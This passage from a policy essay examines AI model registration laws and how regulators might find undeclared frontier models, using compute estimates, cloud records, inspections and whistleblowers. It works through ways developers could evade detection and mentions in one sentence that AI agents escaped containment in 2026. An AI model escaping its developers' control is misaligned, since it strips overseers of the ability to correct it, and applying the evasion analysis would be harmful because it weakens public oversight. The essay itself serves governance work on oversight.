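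The California and New York laws both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their heaviest duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York originally defined large developers by computing power but adopted California's revenue test in the amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

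Both laws require every developer of such a model to publish a short report when it releases the model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year and follow it. They must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. California allows 15 days to report a serious incident, such as a model injuring someone after its developer loses control of it, and New York allows 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger.

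Only New York keeps a register. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a covered model wholly or partly in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer files the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pays a share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details in the statement change or the model changes hands.

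The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but the act does not require a list of the company's models. Unless the office adds a question about them, the register will show which companies build large models but not how many each has, and a developer could file a complete and accurate statement while having a model the state does not know about.

The summaries on internal use partly close this gap, because they cover models that the public may never see. But the developer only has to summarise the assessments it has made, so it has nothing to send about a model it never assessed, although it may then be breaking its own safety plan.

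New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original act allowed $10 million and $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's new office can also, after notice and a hearing, penalize a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its statement or to correct false information in it.

Neither state applies these fines to the duties of smaller developers. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a very large model before it earns $500 million. It must still publish its report and disclose serious incidents, but the RAISE Act sets no fine for failing to do so, and the start-up does not have to join the register.

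### Washington's voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, his first replacement for any part of the 2023 reporting duty. Its threshold is based on a model's ability instead of computing power. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using classified tests of their performance in cyber operations.

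Under the order's voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered. They can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The order sets no penalty for not participating and disclaims any intention to create a licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argued that the president could not have created one without authority from Congress.

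Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it more widely only after the administration approved it in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, since developers now know what may happen if they decline a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June.

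That description fits what happened to the two companies. But a licensing system normally has published criteria and a way to appeal. The administration finalised its framework in August and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) noted in October that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers or who has seen it, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

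The secrecy matters most for developers outside the leading companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large firms have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. Some British researchers failed to register their trials because they had not heard of a public rule, and a small AI developer cannot even look up a classified threshold.

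### Bills in Congress and filing in China

Several proposals in Congress would give federal oversight a statutory basis, but none had become law by early December 2026. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would stop states from enforcing laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Auditors would examine the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). These audits would be the nearest American equivalent to the OPCW's routine inspections, and would likewise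 miss any company the government did not know about.

A Senate draft would go further, giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws. A third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is before the House as H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). If Congress overrides the state laws, New York's register could disappear soon after it opens, and developers would then report only what federal law required.

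The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, describes China's filing system, which includes a review before launch, as a registration process that became a licensing regime. It warns that American vetting could develop the same way.

### Testing the laws against the older regimes

The older regimes found undeclared activity mostly through outside records, tips and accidents. People filed declarations most reliably when something they needed depended on the filing. The table applies those lessons to the four Western schemes.

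| Question | European Union | California | New York | US federal framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone other than the developer report? | No, but companies that build on a model may complain | No, but the law protects some employees who report dangers | No, but anyone may report an incident | No |
| Can officials enter a site that has declared nothing? | No, though they can demand access to a model they know of | No | No | No |
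| Is the penalty for not filing higher than for filing badly? | No, the same maximum applies | No, the same maximum applies | No, the same daily rate applies | No published penalty for either |
| Does a gatekeeper depend on the filing? | No | No | Not yet, though the list of filers is public | In practice, the government itself |

Since only developers have to report, officials have no second list to check their filings against. New York's office must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. But the public can report an incident only after it has happened, and only if it is visible from outside the company. Employees are more likely to know about an undeclared model. California's protections for them may do more to make declarations complete than any of its filing rules, although the American laboratory and chemical programmes received very few useful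 tips.

A right to enter undeclared sites might achieve less for AI than it did for pathogens. The officer who walked into the Reedley warehouse could see at once that it held a laboratory, but an officer who walked into a data centre would see rows of computers and learn almost nothing about what they were training.

The equal penalties in the third row favour developers that publish nothing. A large developer can face a fine for breaking a safety plan it has published or for making a false statement in a published report. One that publishes nothing has committed fewer kinds of violation, and officials will find them harder to prove. But New York's daily fine avoids a weakness of the FDA's, which starts only 30 days after a formal notice. The RAISE Act counts each day that the company fails to file, so a late discovery should mean a larger fine.

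New York also has the beginnings of a gatekeeper. Its office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, which businesses can use to check a supplier quickly. McKernon and colleagues would require that check, but the act does not. The Department of Financial Services also supervises banks and insurers, which buy a lot of software. If it told them to use only listed developers, failing to file a statement could cost a developer far more than $1,000 a day.

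### How heavy the penalties should be

The best argument for light penalties is that the laws cover few developers. A company with more than $500 million in revenue and one of the world's largest models is hard to overlook, and New York could probably draft most of its register from news reports. Such a company also has customers and investors who would dislike a public finding against it. Most of the clinical trial sponsors that received an FDA letter about a missed deadline then complied, and an office with a handful of companies to watch could easily write to all of them.

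The rules are also new, and some are hard to apply. Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York counts later fine-tuning toward training compute, so a model can cross the threshold months after its first training run, and a developer acting in good faith could fail to notice. A large fine would hurt small firms most, and they would spend a greater share of their money on lawyers to avoid it.

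These are good reasons to be lenient with a company that files late or gets a number wrong, but they do less to excuse one that never files. Many of the researchers and chemical companies missing from earlier registers had forgotten the rule or never heard of it, whereas a developer with $500 million in revenue has lawyers to keep track of its legal obligations.

By Becker's formula, the state penalties are a weak deterrent to a company that chooses to hide. Suppose again that a developer saves $5 million by not registering. If New York discovers it after a year, the daily fines would total $365,000, and a first penalty from the attorney general could raise that to about $1.4 million. Hiding would be profitable even if detection were certain, unless prosecutors counted each missing document as a separate violation or customers left. In the EU, if detection were certain, a developer with a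 turnover of €10 billion would have to save more than €300 million for hiding to be profitable. If it saved €5 million, a 2% chance of the full fine would deter it.

The number of developers may not stay small either. The Commission acknowledged in 2024 that its "handful of companies" could change, and falling training costs bring the threshold within reach of firms that officials don't know. A register is most needed to find those firms, which are also the least likely to respond to informal requests because officials will not know where to send them.

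Some specialists also call for stronger powers to investigate. After several AI agents escaped their developers' containment in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports had not been enough. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, the ability to investigate serious cases and a clearer view of the models companies use internally.

Heavier sanctions can still discourage declarations if officials target them badly. Losing two products for nearly three weeks probably hurt Anthropic more than any fine in the state laws would have. But the company had itself announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April, and the government acted against a model it already knew about. Other developers may conclude it is safer to say less about what their models can do.

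## Finding an AI model that was never declared

A developer can hide a model by training it on computers that officials already know about without declaring it, or by training it on secret computers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat these as separate problems and point out that a verification system is about as good as its weakest part, because anyone with something to hide will choose the easier way.

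Undeclared models on known computers are a bigger problem for a national register than models on secret computers. A company that wants to avoid filing a form has little reason to build a secret data centre as well. Secret computers are mainly a problem for treaties, where a government may be hiding them. Most research on detection concerns treaties or export controls, so it often addresses a harder problem than a registry office would face.

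### The trace of a large training run

Training leaves a physical trace because every operation takes time on a chip. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the usual way to estimate it:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the run uses 45 megawatts.

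| Training run | Chip-hours | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in 90 days | 69 million | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10^26 operations in a year | 69 million | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 10^25 operations in 90 days | 6.9 million | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |

The 45-megawatt figure is approximate. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) estimates that 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each, which would reduce the figure to 39 megawatts.

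According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but need large chillers or rows of cooling towers, which few buildings of that size have. A thousand chips need only the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

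A 90-day run at a single site would therefore be visible from orbit at the 10^26 threshold used in California and New York, but not necessarily at the European threshold of 10^25. The developer could split the larger run's 32,000 chips among seven sites, each drawing about 6 megawatts. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart think a government could easily afford extra costs of, say, 30%.

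Seeing a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, which have the same steady demand for power as an AI cluster, and some draw up to 500 megawatts.

### Why the trace is shrinking

Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that this number falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 32,000 chips for 90 days today would, in two years, need about 3,600 chips for the same period. Training it would also take well under 10^26 operations, so a developer in New York would no longer have to declare it.

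As chips become more efficient, training a model that the law still covers takes less power and is harder to detect. Performance per watt has been rising about 1.6-fold a year, according to the same report. If that continues, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would draw about 18 megawatts two years from now and 7 megawatts four years from now, which is below the satellites' detection limit.

Developers may also use hardware that isn't tracked, since most tracking proposals cover only specialised AI chips. If a developer could pool thousands of gaming chips, as cryptocurrency miners have done, the training run would not show up in records of AI chip sales. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice such a large pool.

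Employees, customers and members of the public can learn of a model even if it took little hardware to train. Their reports will matter more as training leaves less physical evidence.

### Records from chip sellers and cloud providers

After the Texas explosion, US officials found unreported chemical plants by comparing two agencies' lists. For AI, they could compare developers' filings with the records of companies that sell or rent chips. If a cloud provider has billed a customer for 69 million chip-hours, that customer could have trained a model with 10^26 operations. Officials would know to question the customer if it has not registered.

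Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit in which a cloud provider would add up each large customer's computing from its bills and usage logs, check the result against all the chip-hours it had billed, and report twice a year. They designed the audit to enforce possible limits on how much computing foreign cloud providers may sell, but a registry office could use the same figures.

The United States has no such audit. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as not enacted. The rule would not have covered American developers.

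On 15 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by renting advanced chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule restricts chip sales to some foreign data centres and requires licences for five more countries, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Licence applications name the end users and quantities, so officials should learn more about who holds chips abroad, but not which models those holders train.

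Sales records also have gaps. The bureau and customs officials can already see the details that exporters file for each shipment, but chips that stay in the United States have no export filing. Abroad, chips often pass through distributors to many small resellers, which makes them hard to trace.

Even so, outside researchers at Epoch AI have linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for about 30 simultaneous runs using 32,000 chips each, although many of those chips probably belong to small, law-abiding owners.

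A developer could avoid the match by splitting its work among several cloud providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud bill, and one that designs its own chips, as Google does, may not appear in a chip seller's records either. Such companies are usually too well known to hide, but they could still leave a model out of their filings.

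The match would also produce false alarms, because a company can use 69 million chip-hours to run a popular chatbot without training anything. The OPCW has a similar problem with chemical trade figures. But far fewer companies buy computing on this scale than trade in chemicals, so a registry office could probably question each one.

### Visits to data centres

Inspection is one of the most popular ideas in the treaty literature. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and most also include challenge inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously.

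Inspectors can count chips and compare serial numbers with sales records, but a determined owner can fool them. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegation that the group had already shipped the real servers and staged non-working replicas bearing manufacturers' labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore check that machines run and verify the identity of the people showing them round.

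Avellar and Grunewald also suggest cheaper ways to check where chips are. An official could pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy. Owners already have procedures for removing chips, since about nine in every 2,000 fail each year and need replacing.

Another method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Nvidia is developing this technology. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

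Locating every chip would not reveal an undeclared model in a known data centre. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors estimate how much computing a cluster could have done, subtract the jobs its owner declared, and check whether the remainder is enough for a large training run. For example, 50,000 chips at the speed used above can do about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If declared jobs account for 90% of that, the remaining 1.6 × 10^25 is too little for a run at New York's threshold but enough for one at Europe's.

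The owner could exaggerate the size of its declared jobs, so inspectors would have to check those too. They could rerun random parts of the training on computers they trust, record samples of the data passing between chips, or measure power use. These methods need more development before they can withstand a determined cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme that requires purpose-built devices in data centres, as well as a separate data centre that both sides have verified. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses traffic in and out of a cluster, which again helps only if inspectors already know the cluster exists.

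Finding a secret cluster is harder. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train on 100,000 H100s under the sea but would struggle to repair them. Hardware in a mine would be easier to maintain. An ordinary industrial building is the simplest place to hide a data centre, because deliveries and staff attract no attention. Inspectors would probably need a tip to choose the right building, much as a stray garden hose led to the discovery of the laboratory in Reedley.

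### People who know about the model

Large models take many people to build. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably omit others who might notice a violation, such as data centre builders.

Suppose each of 287 people has a 0.5% chance of reporting an undeclared model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^287, or about 76%. With a team of 30, it falls to 14%. Colleagues share loyalties and fears, so the real chance could be much lower. A company that is hiding a model will also choose its team carefully, and it may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

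Five of the eight treaty proposals include protection for whistleblowers, and California already protects some employees who report dangers. Baker and colleagues would also let staff confidentially see some of what their employer has declared and regularly meet inspectors in person. With similar access to a model register, an engineer could notice that a model is missing from the company's entry. Most tips to the US chemical security programme had nothing to do with its rules, which suggests that people need to know what a company should have reported before they can report an omission.

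Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies. Like whistleblowing, this requires no new technology, but its effectiveness depends on how well the staff can lie.

Outsiders can help with models that are already public. Google does not disclose how many chips it used to train its Gemini models, but Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates of 12 to 19 "superpods" of 4,096 chips each, or 49,000 to 78,000 chips in total. Such a rough estimate can show that a model is far above a threshold, but not whether a model close to the threshold is above or below it. Epoch AI has also used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify large data centres holding about 15% of the world's leading AI chips, but finding a data centre does not help with a model that a company has never mentioned.

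### Customers who ask for a registration number

Medical journals got researchers to register clinical trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones. McKernon and colleagues want business customers to refuse unregistered AI models in the same way. The registry office would give each model a public identifier and its developer a digital certificate, similar to the one that puts a padlock beside a web address. A phone maker or software company could check the certificate before building a model into its product. McKernon and colleagues suggest starting this duty to refuse 6 to 12 months after the register opens, so that customers have time to learn about it.

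This route does not depend on how much hardware the developer used or where. No Western AI law requires the check yet, and *How to Catch a GPU* lists no similar policy in its eight treaty proposals, perhaps because they focus on controlling hardware.

A journal editor can usually tell that a submitted article reports a trial, but a customer cannot see how much computing went into a model. If a model is not on the register, the customer cannot tell whether the developer broke the law or the model is below the threshold. McKernon and colleagues expect large customers to solve this through contracts in which developers guarantee that a model either is registered or does not need to be. A false guarantee would expose the developer to a claim from its customer as well as a fine.

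App stores, websites that host models and academic conferences could ask for the same number, as some Chinese app stores already do for China's register. But a company that uses a model only internally needs none of them, so this requirement would not affect it, just as a journal's requirement does not affect a trial sponsor who never submits an article.

### What researchers have learned from arms control

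Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest verification systems for nuclear treaties have had no known major failures. Earlier, weaker systems, such as the IAEA's early inspections, missed secret sites, but other evidence exposed those weapons programmes, or the states abandoned them, before they produced a bomb.

The clean record of the strongest systems is encouraging but rests on few cases. Baker found at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and nobody can count attempts that remain secret. The IAEA also relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, so those agencies are partly responsible for its success.

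Baker advises starting with an incomplete system that governments can expand quickly. Nuclear inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) studies five sets of international arrangements and concludes that any AI agreement will probably need strong verification. Its cases also show how much inspectors depend on informants. The IAEA inspected and found violations in Iran only after an Iranian opposition group revealed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, so its inspection powers were valuable mainly once it knew where to look. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that had no formal inspections.

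The broadest comparison, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, June 2026), analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties almost always inspected each other. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international body about half the time. Those inspectors relied on cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors did.

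Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation for AI that would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use. Its inspectors would visit sites when they noticed something unusual or when a member state asked, and would routinely check the largest sites. Unusual computing activity would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This would avoid the political reluctance that left challenge inspections unused in Syria.

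However, the treaty data show only what states agreed to, not which methods caught violators. Triggering inspections automatically would also require a much more reliable signal than the older regimes have had. If the OPCW sent inspectors whenever two states' trade figures disagreed, it would face hundreds of investigations a year.

### How models differ from materials

Nuclear inspectors can detect theft by comparing what enters a plant with what leaves it. This doesn't work for AI models because, like pathogens and unlike chemicals, they can be copied while the original stays in place. A model with 10^12 parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A register can record who trained a model, but not how many copies exist or who has modified them.

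Computing is also general-purpose, since the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast these chips with sarin, which has no civilian use. Sarin is a poor comparison because most OPCW inspections are at ordinary plants making legal products. The more important difference is that inspectors can't tell what a chip has computed by examining it, while a laboratory can identify a chemical from a sample.

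A threshold in training operations is a loose guide to danger. A model trained with twice as much computing is not necessarily more dangerous, whereas two tonnes of a nerve agent can do more harm than one. Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of computing. The registry proposal partly allows for this by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on high-risk subjects. But at the speed used above, 10^23 operations take only about 69,000 chip-hours, or 32 chips for 90 days, which is too little to detect by satellite or from electricity use.

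Qualified inspectors would be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put IAEA and OPCW inspectors' salaries at $80,000 to $130,000, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors might also have to revise their procedures every 6 to 24 months, whereas the OPCW still largely follows procedures from 1997. The shortage would affect a registry office less than a treaty body, because comparing bills with filings requires accountants more than machine-learning engineers.

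AI's narrow supply chain gives inspectors a large advantage that they lack with chemicals and pathogens. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Few developers can afford the largest training runs, and those that can leave contracts, bills and building permits behind, which is far more evidence than a fertiliser dealer or a scientist storing pathogens in an old freezer leaves.

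This is partly why some researchers are optimistic. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about how long verification would remain effective. They expect that as chips and training methods improve, governments will eventually be unable to prevent violations involving models at any fixed level of ability. They see verification as a way to watch the newest models and gain time to prepare defences.

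### Burdens and secrets

One objection to registers is that they burden honest companies, which have to answer questions and keep their entries up to date, while developers that don't file avoid the work. McKernon and colleagues reply that a short form, in a format that several countries could share, would keep the burden small. Developers would need to maintain full details only for the most capable model in a family of related models.

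A short form makes honest declaration less work, but companies that hide their models still have an advantage. To remove that advantage, the authority has to find the companies that have not filed. Honest developers would therefore benefit more if the authority spent any additional money on comparing cloud bills with the register than on inspecting those developers again.

The other main objection is that a register could expose secrets. A single database of training methods, data sources and security measures would be a tempting target for spies and competitors. McKernon and colleagues propose keeping most of each entry confidential, but a government database can still leak.

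Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their civil nuclear facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. This shows that governments will share sensitive facts when they see enough benefit. This precedent is less reassuring for a company, because a rival that learns how the company trained a model may be able to copy the method.

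Concerns about trade secrets have also blocked verification before. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it might have revealed companies' proprietary information.

The objection is much stronger against treaty verification than against a register. Under the system that Baker and colleagues describe, developers would have to declare their models' weights, training data and code, so the system needs technology that can check this information without revealing it. A register requires none of these, only a description. Baker and colleagues also note that who owns computers is less sensitive than what they are used for. An authority could therefore first collect the owners' names and the number of chips each holds, and request technical details only when those figures do not match a developer's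 filing.
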